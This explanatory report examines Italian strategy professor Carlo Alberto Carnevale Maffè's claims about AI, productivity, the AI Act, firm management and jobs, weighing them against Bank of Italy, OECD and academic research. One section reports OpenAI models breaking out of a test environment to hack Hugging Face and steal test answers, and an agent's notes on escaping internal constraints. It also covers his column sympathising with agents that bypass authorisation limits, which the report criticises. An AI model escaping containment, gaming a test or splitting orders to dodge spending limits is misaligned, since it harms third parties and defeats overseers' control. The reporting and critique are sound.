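# Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè on artificial intelligence, productivity, firms and jobs in Italy

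## Who Carnevale Maffè is, and why he expects Italy to gain little from AI

Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè is an Italian management scholar who teaches strategy at SDA Bocconi School of Management, the business school of Bocconi University in Milan. He also comments on the economy, including what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to Italian firms and workers. Many of his arguments concern generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. He expects it to raise productivity unevenly across the world, with Italy gaining less than most countries, and he connects the difference to data, computing infrastructure and the weakness of Europe's AI industry.

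SDA Bocconi's profile, *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè*, lists him as Associate Professor of Practice of Strategy and Entrepreneurship, with a degree in political science from the University of Milan and a master's in international economics and management. Bocconi's staff page, *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffe'*, includes management consulting among his courses. He approaches productivity as a strategist, and most of the figures he presents come from other people. He is also an economic editorialist for Mediaset's television news, has coordinated programmes for Radio24, and writes columns for the daily Il Foglio. He presents the economics podcast Don Chisciotte with Oscar Giannino and Renato Cifarelli, according to Pod Engine's directory entry, *Don Chisciotte*.

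According to a biography from UPA (2026), the Italian advertisers' association, he also teaches at the University of Lausanne, chairs ASM Energia (an energy company in the A2A group), and sits on the boards of the technology companies Kirey Group and Deda Group and of venture capital funds. Some of these companies stand to gain when Italian firms spend more on technology, as he urges them to do.

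### What he has put on record

The earliest dated source for Carnevale Maffè's views on AI is a Vanity Fair article on ChatGPT from February 2023, a few months after its release. Carnevale Maffè's *A.I. & PRODUTTIVITA’* (2024), a slide deck for a talk in Rome on 13 November 2024, is the fullest statement of his views on productivity and is available on The Innovation Group's website. Carnevale Maffè's *Dual-Use Education* (2026), a deck for a talk on education policy and AI in Rome on 14 January 2026, reuses several of the earlier slides.

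Between the two, Carnevale Maffè spoke in Varese to the local assembly of Confapi, an association of small and medium-sized firms. Mancino (2025), in *Assemblea generale di Confapi*, announced the speech for 27 May 2025. The next day, SaronnoNews' *Sotto il segno della sostenibilità Confapi Varese al bivio del futuro* (2025) reported his remarks on the economy. On 11 June, VareseNews' *Non correggo più i compiti ma i prompt che i miei studenti* (2025) reported his remarks on how ChatGPT had changed his teaching.

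His 2026 columns are more about sovereignty and security than productivity. His column of 19 June (*Il Foglio*, 2026) was about President Sergio Mattarella's warning that AI challenges the territorial state. On 25 June he wrote in *Il Foglio* about Emma, a chatbot from the Italian company Egomnia that was meant as an answer to dependence on Big Tech but became a national joke. On 24 July Carnevale Maffè (2026) wrote about a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the summary above the column presents the incident as good news for innovation. The podcast's episode of 2 October 2026 was about AI and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Its title means roughly that Europe cannot become intelligent one country at a time, but readers cannot tell from it which of the three presenters argued what.

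So the main source for his argument about productivity is his slides. The headings are his own claims, but the charts under them are usually other people's, and the slides don't include what he said aloud to connect or qualify them. Any missing steps in an argument that are filled in below are marked as reconstructions.

### Low productivity as the root of stagnation

Labour productivity is output, usually value added, per worker or per hour worked. Value added is what a firm's sales are worth after subtracting the goods and services it bought in. The measure matters because a country's output is simply hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so that, to a close approximation:

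growth of output = growth of hours worked + growth of output per hour

A country with an ageing workforce cannot count on the first term for long. In the January 2026 deck, Carnevale Maffè wrote that Italy is the only large European country that has not grown since 2000, and he attributed the stagnation to low productivity.

The second half of that claim follows almost by definition from the formula, and it doesn't explain why productivity is low. Fabiano Schivardi and Tom Schmitz offer a partial answer in a 2020 study of information technology in southern Europe, which the Bank of Italy's researchers cite at length. In their model, fitted to firm-level data, differences in how far firms adopted computers and how much they gained from them explain 35% of the productivity gap that opened between Italy and Germany from 1995 to 2008. This supports Carnevale Maffè's premise that Italy's productivity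 problem is partly about technology, but it also places a good part of the problem inside firms.

### The diagnosis, step by step

He starts from the claim, used as a heading in both decks, that generative AI will affect productivity unevenly across the world and that "data-rich" economies will benefit more. Neither deck defines "data-rich". In Varese he told small firms to become data-rich companies, so the term seems to describe an economy whose firms hold a lot of usable digital data. He probably reasons that every firm can rent the same general model, so the advantage goes to firms that can give it their own orders, drawings, contracts and maintenance records. That is plausible, but the heading alone is a hypothesis. Testing it would require a measure of how much usable data firms hold in each country, which he doesn't provide.

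Carnevale Maffè's evidence concerns infrastructure. He asked in a slide heading whether Italians want to celebrate the wedding of generative AI with the dried figs of the AS/400, an IBM business computer from 1988. Dried figs are the proverbial fare of a feast done on the cheap. The slide gave the number of data centres in each country as of March 2024: 5,381 in the United States, 521 in Germany, 514 in the United Kingdom, 315 in France and 168 in Italy. Another slide put the Mediterranean's share of capacity at under 10% of Europe's and about 1.6% of the world's. He added that countries with the most expensive energy will lose out as computing expands, that Europe's electricity grids are the oldest in the world, and that distribution networks will have to be redesigned to carry the new demand.

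The count of data centres is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States has 32 times as many as Italy, but it also has nearly six times as many people, so it has roughly five and a half times as many per head. A count also treats a small server room and a huge campus alike. By this measure China, with 449, is behind both Germany and Britain, which is hard to reconcile with his own slides on Chinese strength in AI. And an Italian manufacturer can keep its data on a server in Frankfurt, so energy prices and grids affect where companies will build data centres much more directly than they affect whether an Italian firm can use AI well.

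The last part of the diagnosis concerns who makes the technology. According to the 2024 headings, China has more than 61% of AI patents, the United States 21% and Europe no more than 2%. The United States leads the European Union by 109 to 7 in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Americans have founded nearly 5,000 AI start-ups, and the EU fewer than 1,000. According to another heading, Europe puts too little money into start-ups, but the figures in it (22% for Europe, 43% for the United States, 30% for China) are shares of the number of deals, not of the sums invested. The counts are at least two years old, and patent counts reflect filing habits as well as invention. Still, nobody seriously disputes that Europe trails in making AI, though there is disagreement about how much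 that harms a country like Italy.

### Two numbers that need care: 1.8% and 33%

He took his figure for the expected gain from a chart that he credits to Accenture and Frontier Economics and dates to 2024. His heading reads "Impacts of AI on value added: Italy last at 1.8%". Italy is also last for labour productivity in a second chart from the same source, which he showed again in January 2026.

The heading on value added gives neither a period nor a unit, so the 1.8% could mean very different things. If AI makes the Italian economy 1.8% bigger once and for all, the gain is small. If 1.8% is a yearly growth rate, the economy would be almost a fifth larger after ten years, and the relevant question would be how much of that growth would have happened anyway. Without a period and a baseline, the figure can support the ranking at most. Accenture is a consulting company that sells AI projects,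 and Frontier Economics is an economic consultancy. A table that ranks a country last can help sell such projects, which is a reason to examine the method before relying on the result.

A third chart from the same source gives some reason to be less pessimistic. It shows manufacturing, information technology and financial services as the sectors with the most growth potential from AI, and Italy has a large manufacturing sector.

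The other number is for the United States and comes from a slide headed "The USA project productivity growth of 33% in 20 years". According to the slide's note, the baseline, which is the path against which a forecaster measures any additional effect, follows the current projection of the Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's forecasting body, of 1.5% productivity growth a year. That rate compounds to about 33% over 19 years and 35% over 20, so it accounts for the whole figure and leaves no separate contribution from AI. The Budget Office may have included some effect of new technology in its 1.5%, but this is unclear from the note. Either way, the 33% is not a measure of what AI will bring the United States, though an audience at a talk on AI and productivity would naturally take it for one, and it is not comparable with Italy's 1.8%.

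### What the Bank of Italy's researchers estimate

*L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues, June 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, appeared after both decks and is a better basis for judging Italy's prospects. It brings together data on adoption, a test on firms and long-run projections. It gives the views of its ten authors, not those of the Bank.

The adoption data partly support him. In the Bank's survey of firms with at least 20 workers, the share using AI doubled to 27% in 2025 and reached 32% at the start of 2026, but only 5% of firms use it intensively. On comparable 2025 data for firms with ten or more workers, Italy was four points below the EU average and almost ten below Germany. In a 2025 survey that also covered German and Spanish firms, intensive use of generative AI was about the same in all three countries, at under 4%, so hardly any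 firms had rebuilt their work around it. Italy trailed Germany and Spain because a smaller share of its firms were experimenting with the tools or using them in a limited way.

The researchers then looked for effects of AI adoption on Italian firms. They followed about 900 firms from 2022 to 2026 and compared changes in those that adopted AI in 2024, 2025 or 2026 with changes over the same period in similar firms that had not yet done so. They matched the firms by sector, size, area and earlier inclination to invest in advanced technology. They found no systematic effect on turnover per worker, employment or investment. Among firms in the survey that use AI, 70% reported no effect on labour productivity so far, while half expected a positive one within three years. Bellomarini and colleagues warn that the period may be too short. The costs of reorganising come first and the benefits later,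 as they did with computers in the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Most economists estimate AI's long-run effect on productivity by multiplying four factors: the share of tasks exposed to AI (those that overlap with what AI can do), the share of those tasks where using it is profitable, how much firms save when they use it, and the weight of labour in the activities concerned. The result is a ten-year gain in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Two well-known estimates show how much the result depends on these factors.

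| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share where AI pays | Saving | Labour's weight | Gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2025) | 0.199 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The second estimate is nearly ten times the first, and about half of the gap, measured in logarithms, comes from the first column. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, applied the method sector by sector, added the links through which cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in others, and raised the result by half to allow for the investment that follows. They estimated that AI would add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 countries. For Italy, the estimates range from 0.19 points if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did to 0.89 if it spreads as fast as mobile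 phones did.

Bellomarini and colleagues also report a model with newer and more detailed tables of trade between industries, in which people work somewhat more as wages rise. In this model, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to Italy's productivity growth over ten years with slow adoption, 0.7 with medium adoption and 1.1 with fast adoption. These gains would compound to raise productivity by about 2% over the decade with slow adoption and nearly 12% with fast adoption. In the fast case, manufacturing contributes the most to growth in value added, with 2 points over the decade, compared with 1 point from trade and 0.8 from professional services.

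The estimate could be much too high or much too low. It depends on two assumptions that are optimistic for Italy, that firms pass all their savings on in lower prices and that workers can move between sectors. But it also leaves out the gains that may come if AI speeds up research, including research on AI.

These figures give him some support on Italy's ranking, since its slow case is at the bottom of the G7 range and its fast case is well below the top. But they don't show that Italy must gain little, because an extra 1.1 points a year would be a large gain for an economy he describes as stagnant for a quarter of a century. In these models, how quickly firms adopt AI matters more than which country they are in, since the gap between Italy's slow and fast cases is larger than the gap between its fast case and the best in the G7.

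### Building AI or using it well

The main rival to his diagnosis is the view that a country gains from AI chiefly by using it well, whoever builds it. The best evidence for this view is the history of computers. Italian and German firms could buy much the same machines, and Italy still fell behind. In Schivardi and Schmitz's model, subsidies for technology or education were not enough to narrow the gap, and only measures that dealt directly with poor management worked. The reasons firms give today also support this view. Roughly 10% of Italian firms had considered AI by 2025 but not adopted it. Very few of these firms thought AI would be useless to them, and the most common obstacle in every size class was a lack of skills. On this view, America's lead in foundation models, 109 to 7, does not stop an Italian toolmaker from gaining, because it can rent American models.

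Domestic production does matter in some respects. Bellomarini and colleagues describe a gap between general tools, which any firm can buy, and custom systems, which only large firms can afford, with too few suppliers of ready-made applications in between. They want common data standards and easier access to computing centres, both close to his own concerns. They also warn that suppliers with market power can absorb part of any subsidy by charging more, and that this is hard to correct when the suppliers are foreign. These are reasons to support Italian software firms and shared data much more than an Italian rival to ChatGPT, which he probably would not be keen to finance either, judging by his column on Emma.

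His remarks in Varese were closer to the rival view than his slides are. According to SaronnoNews, he told the small firms that Europe had lost its lead over 20 years by investing too little in technology and services, and that the real problem was the lag in intangible assets. He also said that productivity rises "with innovation, not with building bonuses", the tax breaks with which Italian governments have subsidised home renovation.

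## What he says Italian firms must do, and what he says regulation costs them

Carnevale Maffè gave his most direct advice to Italian firms in his June 2025 speech to Confapi in Varese. According to VareseNews, he said firms must become rich in data, train people, act faster with less bureaucracy, and stop filling their boards with "accountants, cousins and lovers" and appoint competent people instead.

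He argued that AI is a learning process, so a firm without data has no intelligence to draw on and will be left out. His argument about boards, which was unrelated to AI, was that young people will not join firms run in this way.

To support his case for training, he said that Italy and Greece are last in Europe for AI skills. The newspaper gives no source, but a likely one is a chart in his 2024 deck, taken from a 2023 OECD study, that shows the share of workers with AI skills in each OECD country. The study counted specialists able to develop and maintain AI systems, who made up less than 0.3% of employment. A low rank on that measure would mean that Italy has few machine-learning engineers, but most of his audience needed office staff and technicians who can use AI tools well. Italy is weak in broader digital skills, but not last. In Eurostat's 2023 survey, about 46% of Italians had at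 least basic digital skills, compared with 56% in the EU and 52% in Greece, while Poland, Bulgaria and Romania ranked below Italy.

### Sensors, actuators and service orders

Carnevale Maffè seems to use "bureaucracy" to mean firms' own procedures as well as the state's. In the 2024 deck, he wrote that firms had used language processing and computer vision to build the "cognitive sensors" of their processes, and that large language models were now becoming "organisational actuators". The metaphor comes from control engineering, where a sensor measures something and an actuator acts on it. For example, a camera might spot a scratched part, and a model might then write to the supplier, order a replacement and change the production plan.

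He added that the workflow of a process "collapses" into a language model, which someone has to instruct in advance and give context. So in his view managers should stop writing service orders, the internal memos that tell staff how to do things, and start training a model.

A made-up example is purchase approval in a firm of 40 people. Under the current service order, department heads can spend up to €500, the production manager approves anything up to €5,000 and the owner signs the rest. A fitter who needs seals for a press emails the office, where an assistant collects quotes, looks up the last price paid and waits for a signature.

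In the reorganised firm, the fitter types the request as a sentence. Software, acting as the sensor, extracts prices and delivery dates from the suppliers' quotes. A language model compares them with past orders, drafts the purchase order and sends it to whoever is authorised to approve it, or places it directly if it is under €500. The manager gives the model the spending limits, fifty past decisions and the reasons for the unusual ones, rather than writing a memo. She then runs it on last year's requests and corrects its mistakes before letting it spend money.

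If the firm handles 60 requests a month and each takes 15 minutes less, it saves 180 hours a year, worth €5,400 at €30 an hour. If setting up the system takes 80 hours of staff time (€2,400) and the software costs €1,800 a year, the firm gains €1,200 in the first year and €3,600 in each later year. A firm of ten people with 15 requests a month would save only €1,350 a year, less than the software costs.

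The example also shows where his slogan goes too far. The manager still needs written spending limits to test the model and to establish who allowed a purchase that went wrong. She should also set those limits in the accounting or banking software, where the model cannot change them, because it may misread a quote or follow an instruction that a dishonest supplier has hidden in one. She is giving the model instructions and examples, not "training" it in the technical sense of changing its parameters, which would be more expensive and less feasible for a small firm.

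### What research suggests about the advice

Research on earlier technologies supports the idea that firms must reorganise to benefit from new ones. Erik Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran studied American manufacturing plants that used predictive analytics, software that makes forecasts from a firm's data. They found productivity gains only in plants that also had substantial IT capital, educated workers or production designed for an efficient flow of work. This fits the early evidence on AI in Italy. Very few Italian firms use AI intensively, and Bank of Italy researchers have found no systematic effect on turnover per worker.

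Good evidence also supports his complaint about cousins. In *Diagnosing the Italian Disease* (2017), Bruno Pellegrino and Luigi Zingales traced much of Italy's productivity slowdown to firms' failure to exploit information technology, which they attributed to choosing and rewarding managers for loyalty rather than merit. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2007) studied changes of chief executive in Danish firms. Because a firm's condition may influence whether the family appoints a relative, they used the sex of the departing executive's first-born child to isolate the effect of the appointment. The child's sex affects the chance of a family succession but should not otherwise affect profits. Appointing a relative cut the operating return on assets by at least four percentage points.

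Neither study is about AI or gives a reason to remove accountants, who may be the only outsiders on a small family firm's board. Many of the smallest Italian companies have a sole director and no board. For them, his demand means hiring a capable manager from outside the family and giving that manager real authority, which is a lot to ask of an owner.

He leaves firm size out of his four demands, though it probably matters as much as the board. According to Eurostat, 41% of large EU firms used AI in 2024, compared with 11% of small ones. The purchasing example suggests one reason, since much of the cost of setting up and running a system is the same whether it handles 15 requests a month or 600. Small firms can get around this by growing, merging, or buying a finished product whose developer spreads the cost over thousands of customers.

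### What a firm with little data can do

His premise that a firm needs a lot of data was truer of older AI than it is of language models. To predict when a press will fail, a firm needs records of many past failures, and a workshop with three presses may never have enough. A language model is already trained on text from outside the firm, so to draft a quotation it needs only the price list, the customer's request and a few good past quotations, which almost any firm can find. To translate a manual or summarise a tender, it may need only the document itself.

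The firm's own records still matter when a task depends on facts only the firm knows. In the purchasing example, the model cannot detect that a price is too high if the past invoices are only on paper. So "become rich in data" is better advice if it means keeping orderly digital records of orders, prices, faults and customers rather than collecting as much data as possible. A small firm could start with tasks that need little of its own data, and digitise the records for one process at a time.

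A firm could also pool data with others through an association such as Confapi, or use data that its machines already produce. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products the right to obtain the data those products generate and share it with a third party. A small manufacturer can therefore ask for readings that the maker of its machines used to keep to itself. Here a European regulation helps firms do what he told them to do in Varese.

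### The 14 steps for an education app

He usually presents regulation as a cost. In the 2024 deck, he invited his audience to try developing an AI application in Europe after the AI Act, and listed 14 things a start-up must do before releasing an education app. The list is a fair guide to the law's main requirements, but it treats every education app as high-risk and assigns some duties to the wrong party.

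The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, or monitor exams for cheating. An app that grades exams is normally high-risk, while one that only explains grammar when a pupil asks is probably not. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it for work. The table applies the 14 steps to an Italian start-up whose app is high-risk.

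| Steps on the slide (article) | What they mean for the Italian start-up |
|---|---|
| Risk management, data quality, technical documentation, event logs, interpretable output, human oversight, cybersecurity (9–15) | All seven apply. Small firms may use a simplified form for the documentation. |
| Quality management system (17) | Applies in proportion to the firm's size. |
| Maintaining all of this for ten years (18) | The duty is to keep the documents available to the authorities for ten years. |
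| Authorised representative in the EU (22) | Does not apply. Only providers outside the EU need one. |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (27) | Falls on the school, as deployer. |
| Conformity assessment with a designated authority, and a certificate (43) | The start-up assesses its own system and needs no outside certificate. |
| EU declaration of conformity (47) | Applies. |
| Registration in a database of all AI applications (49) | Applies, but the database is mainly for high-risk systems. |

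Twelve of the 14 duties therefore remain, and the conformity assessment is much lighter than the slide suggests. Among stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act.

The slide is also misleading about fines. It gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies but the lower one for small and medium-sized firms, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million risks a fine of at most €30,000 for these breaches.

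None of the 14 duties applied when he gave the talk, and none applies now. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as education apps and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers of systems meant for public authorities, which probably include state schools, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

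The slide leaves out the transparency duties that an education start-up now has to meet. Most of these duties have applied since August 2026, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December to mark the output as artificial.

His broader complaint is better supported than his list. In the amending regulation, EU lawmakers acknowledged that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected, because technical standards and national authorities were late. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), so a start-up could not be sure whether its own system did. White & Case warn that the delay gives businesses more time to comply but does not materially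 reduce the work.

Most Italian firms will use AI rather than sell it, and the Act imposes much lighter obligations on users than on sellers. The purchasing system in the example above is not high-risk. If the same firm used AI to screen job applicants, the system would probably be high-risk, and the firm would have duties as a deployer, such as assigning a competent person to oversee the system.

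The 2026 changes matter more to Italy's many machine builders than the rules for education apps do. Lawmakers took machinery out of the full high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. They also clarified that AI used only to optimise performance or check aspects of quality unrelated to safety is not a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone.

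One of the duties lawmakers softened was close to his own advice. Since February 2025 the Act had required firms that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Lawmakers accepted that this burdened smaller businesses, so firms now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The change reduces paperwork, as he wants, but also puts less pressure on firms to train people.

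### Italy's own AI law

On 22 September 2025, a few days after parliament passed Law 132/2025, Carnevale Maffè wrote about it in Il Foglio. The headline translates roughly as "The AI law that wanted to chase Europe, and perhaps has overtaken it". According to the summary below it, Italy finally has an "anthropocentric and responsible" law on AI and now lacks only the AI. Judging from these lines, he argues that Italy is adding national rules to Europe's for an industry it barely has.

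The European Commission also had doubts about national rules. According to Burelli, it sent Italy a detailed opinion on the bill on 4 November 2024, under a procedure that lets it object to national technical rules before they become law. The Chamber of Deputies amended the bill, approved it on 25 June 2025 and returned it to the Senate, according to Agrati (2025). The final law provides that it creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, which weakens the idea that Italy has overtaken Europe. But it does affect some small businesses, because lawyers, accountants and other professionals must tell clients which AI systems they use.

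The government argued that the law would help firms. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible for innovation, told the weekly magazine Panorama (2025) that it gives them clear rules and predictable timescales, and helps small firms and start-ups get from prototype to market faster. The law also allows up to €1 billion of public venture capital for AI and related technologies. But venture capital goes to companies that build technology, so a 40-person firm that wants to reorganise its purchasing will see little of it. In an interview with Cruciani (2025), Butti said that creating good, legally usable datasets was a crucial area for investment, which is close to Carnevale Maffè's own priority.

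Later events have cast doubt on Butti's promise of certainty. In November 2025 Andrea Boscaro and Marco Leonardi warned in Il Foglio that Italy was pressing ahead while the EU delayed, and risked uncertainty and extra regulation with no benefit. Roberto (2026) reported in *Il “fascisti” di Tajani, lo stop sul riconoscimento facciale (e a Mantovano)* that a measure to implement the AI Act in Italy was delayed at the end of July 2026 after a dispute between two governing parties. Such delays can be as troublesome for a firm as a strict rule, because the firm cannot plan for requirements that do not yet exist.

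### The Hugging Face incident

Carnevale Maffè made his fullest argument against precautionary regulation in a column about a cyberattack. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said the attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no tampering with public models.

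Carnevale Maffè (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack and the digital Prometheus*, called the incident good news for innovation. He blamed "an architect who forgot to close a door properly" rather than a machine that had learned to escape. He argued that engineers load bridges until they fail, and that breaking one rule can teach more than obeying a thousand. He was most encouraged that the companies found, analysed and disclosed the flaw. If admitting a mistake brings a lot of new regulation, he argued, the next company will hide its mistake. He also argued that heavy rules protect large companies, which can afford thousands of lawyers and compliance officers. He compared good regulation to a guardrail and bad regulation to a wall, and still wanted constraints, but ones that incorporate lessons from incidents.

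People who worry about AI safety drew the opposite lesson. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, stressed that OpenAI had lost control of its models and did not notice for several days. Safety experts pointed out that the models seemed to have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. The company had promised to halt further development at that level until it had adequate safeguards. The column also cited a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack.

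The badly closed door explains how the models got out, but not why they went on to attack another company. The comparison with bridges is also weak, because engineers test a bridge with nobody on it, whereas OpenAI's test damaged a company that had not agreed to take part. The openness he praises began with the victim, Hugging Face, which reported the attack to law enforcement and published its account before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

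The incident partly supports his warning about precaution. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use an open model on its own machines, but said this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. His concern about hiding mistakes is also reasonable, but it is a reason to protect companies that report incidents promptly, which lawmakers could do while still requiring secure test environments.

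The column is also hard to reconcile with his advice to firms. He expressed sympathy for an agent that treats a limit as an organisational problem, and compared it to a colleague who bypasses three levels of authorisation to deliver a project on time. In the 40-person firm, such an agent might split a €2,000 order into five to stay under its €500 limit, and an owner who expected that would not let it place orders.

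## Which jobs he expects AI to replace, and which to make more productive

In a heading in both of his slide decks, Carnevale Maffè predicts that generative AI will replace people in legal and administrative work, have limited effects on manual and outdoor jobs, and raise productivity in all other activities. In Varese he named a broader group, saying that AI would most affect everyone who works with knowledge, including managers, administrative staff and professors.

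### The Goldman Sachs report behind the forecast

The heading is an almost literal translation of a Goldman Sachs chart title, although there is no credit in the slide's text. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published the chart in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* in March 2023, less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

They used a US database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations and sorts them into 39 kinds of activity. They judged that AI could do 13 of these, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. Completing tax forms for a small business rates 4, while ruling on a complicated motion in court rates 6. From this they calculated each occupation's exposure, the share of its work that AI could do. They assumed, for illustration, that AI would probably replace jobs with an exposure of at least 50%, assist people in jobs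 with 10–49%, and not affect the rest. On that assumption, AI would replace 7% of American employment, assist 63% and not affect 30%.

| Occupational group, United States | Share of work AI could do |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 46% |
| Legal | 44% |
| Management | 32% |
| Computing and mathematics | 29% |
| Education and libraries | 27% |
| All occupations | 25% |
| Production | 9% |
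| Construction and extraction | 6% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4% |

Legal and administrative work both average less than 50%, so even there the economists expected AI to replace only some occupations, a detail his heading omits. The low figures for manual work largely reflect the economists' assumption that AI would not automate any occupation whose workers spend much of their time outdoors or on physical labour.

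### Why exposure is not job loss

Another heading in Carnevale Maffè's 2024 deck gives 18% as the share of work worldwide that AI could automate, with larger effects in developed countries. This figure also matches one from Hatzius and colleagues, who adjusted their American and European estimates for each country's mix of industries and assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies. It is a share of work rather than of workers, and they gave no date by which AI would do it. In January 2026 two Goldman economists, one of them Briggs, estimated that AI could automate 25% of American work hours (Fortune, 2026). The 2023 estimate for the United States was also about a quarter, although AI has improved a great deal since then.

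His figure for legal work is harder to trace. VareseNews reported him as saying that, according to "some studies", legal jobs would shrink by up to 40% as AI tools replaced them. The nearest match is Goldman's estimate of 44% exposure. If that is the source, which is only a guess, he or the newspaper presented an estimate of exposure as a forecast of job cuts.

The two are very different. The number of people a law office needs depends on how many cases it has and how many hours each case takes:

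staff needed = cases × hours per case ÷ hours each person works

Suppose AI could do 44% of the work on each case, but in practice does half of that because clients want a lawyer to handle the rest. Hours per case fall by 22%. If lower fees bring in 15% more cases, the office needs 0.78 × 1.15 = 0.90 of its old staff, a cut of 10%. With 28% more cases, it needs as many staff as before. Staff would fall by 40% only if AI did nearly all the work it could and lower fees brought in very few extra cases.

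Actual use of AI is also well below its potential. Passerini and Seghezzi (2026), in *IA, lavoro e trasformazione sociale*, cite research by Massenkoff and McCrory that found a wide gap between the two in legal support, mainly because of regulation and organisational inertia.

The Italian press also treats exposure to AI as replacement by it. ANSA's *Verso mezzo milione di persone già licenziate, il prezzo alto dell'IA* (2026) concluded that AI could replace one worker in four from an International Labour Organization estimate that 25% of the world's employment is in potentially exposed occupations. Sacchi, Buzzelli and colleagues (2026), in *L'IA nel mercato del lavoro italiano*, report a 2024 Bank of Italy estimate that about 15 million Italian workers, almost 70% of the workforce, are in exposed jobs. But after allowing for jobs in which AI complements people, the bank's researchers counted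 4.75 million at potential risk of displacement.

### Marking prompts instead of papers

AI has taken over some of the tasks in Carnevale Maffè's own job without replacing him, as these studies predict for most professionals. He told the firms in Varese that he could no longer look at an exam because he did not know whether the student or ChatGPT had done it. Instead of assignments, he now marks the prompts, or instructions, that students give ChatGPT.

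A prompt shows whether a student can frame a problem, but it is weaker evidence of whether the student would notice a wrong answer. Employers will care about both. His university, Bocconi, has tested how the two kinds of skill combine in an experiment with 1,053 first-year students, who all worked on the same practical problem for the university. Researchers gave one group training in causal reasoning, one group ChatGPT with GPT-4o, one group both and one group neither. According to Bocconi's summary, ChatGPT led to better evaluations, while critical thinking broadened the students' ideas. That is a reason to keep marking some reasoning that students do without AI.

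### What the consulting studies found

In 2024 he relied on evidence about management consultants for his forecast of higher productivity. His slides present a study from that year by M. Rencricca and J. Zanobini, which puts the saving in working time from ChatGPT at about 20%. To achieve this, consultants need training in prompting, skill with the tool and enough expertise to verify the results. The saving also varies by task. The chart shows reductions of between 7% and 31% on several tasks, but also two figures of +228% and +432%, which seem to be for tasks that took far longer with ChatGPT. Only about half of the firms that introduced the tool trained people to use it.

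Another slide from the same study compares this 20% with results from "renowned research centres". It credits Harvard with finding that consultants using GPT-4 worked 25.1% faster and completed 12.2% more tasks, and MIT with finding that AI improves performance by up to 40%. It lists a 19% fall on unsuitable tasks under both Harvard and MIT.

The figures repeat because both sets come from one experiment. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Harvard and MIT, published it in 2023 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. On tasks within the model's abilities, those with GPT-4 were faster, finished more and produced work that graders scored about 40% higher. On a business problem the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong,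 consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The slide therefore shows one result twice, which an audience would count as two independent confirmations. The slide also attributes the gains in speed and output to people trained in prompting, whereas the paper reports them for GPT-4 users in general.

These results are dated, because newer models can do much that GPT-4 could not. So far, newer evidence mostly suggests that doing tasks faster does not change people's earnings or working hours. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked Danish workers' answers about chatbots to administrative records. They found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero, even where workplaces had reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles. Carbonara (2025) reviews the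 wider literature and also reports no statistically significant average effect of AI adoption on employment or wages.

A slide Carnevale Maffè used in January 2026 quotes a report that the consultancy McKinsey uses about 25,000 AI agents alongside 40,000 employees, so that more than a third of its workforce "is no longer human". The arithmetic is right, but comparing agents with employees isn't meaningful, because one employee can start an agent in minutes and ten small agents may do less than one large one. The number of consultants McKinsey hires each year would be far more informative.

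### "Low firing, low hiring"

Another heading in the 2026 deck is "AI: low firing, low hiring". An employer can shrink an office without dismissing anyone. If 10% of the staff in an office of 100 retire or resign each year, and the employer fills only 60% of the vacancies, the office has 96 people after one year and about 88 after three. Newcomers find 40% fewer openings in the first year than if every vacancy were filled, and even fewer later.

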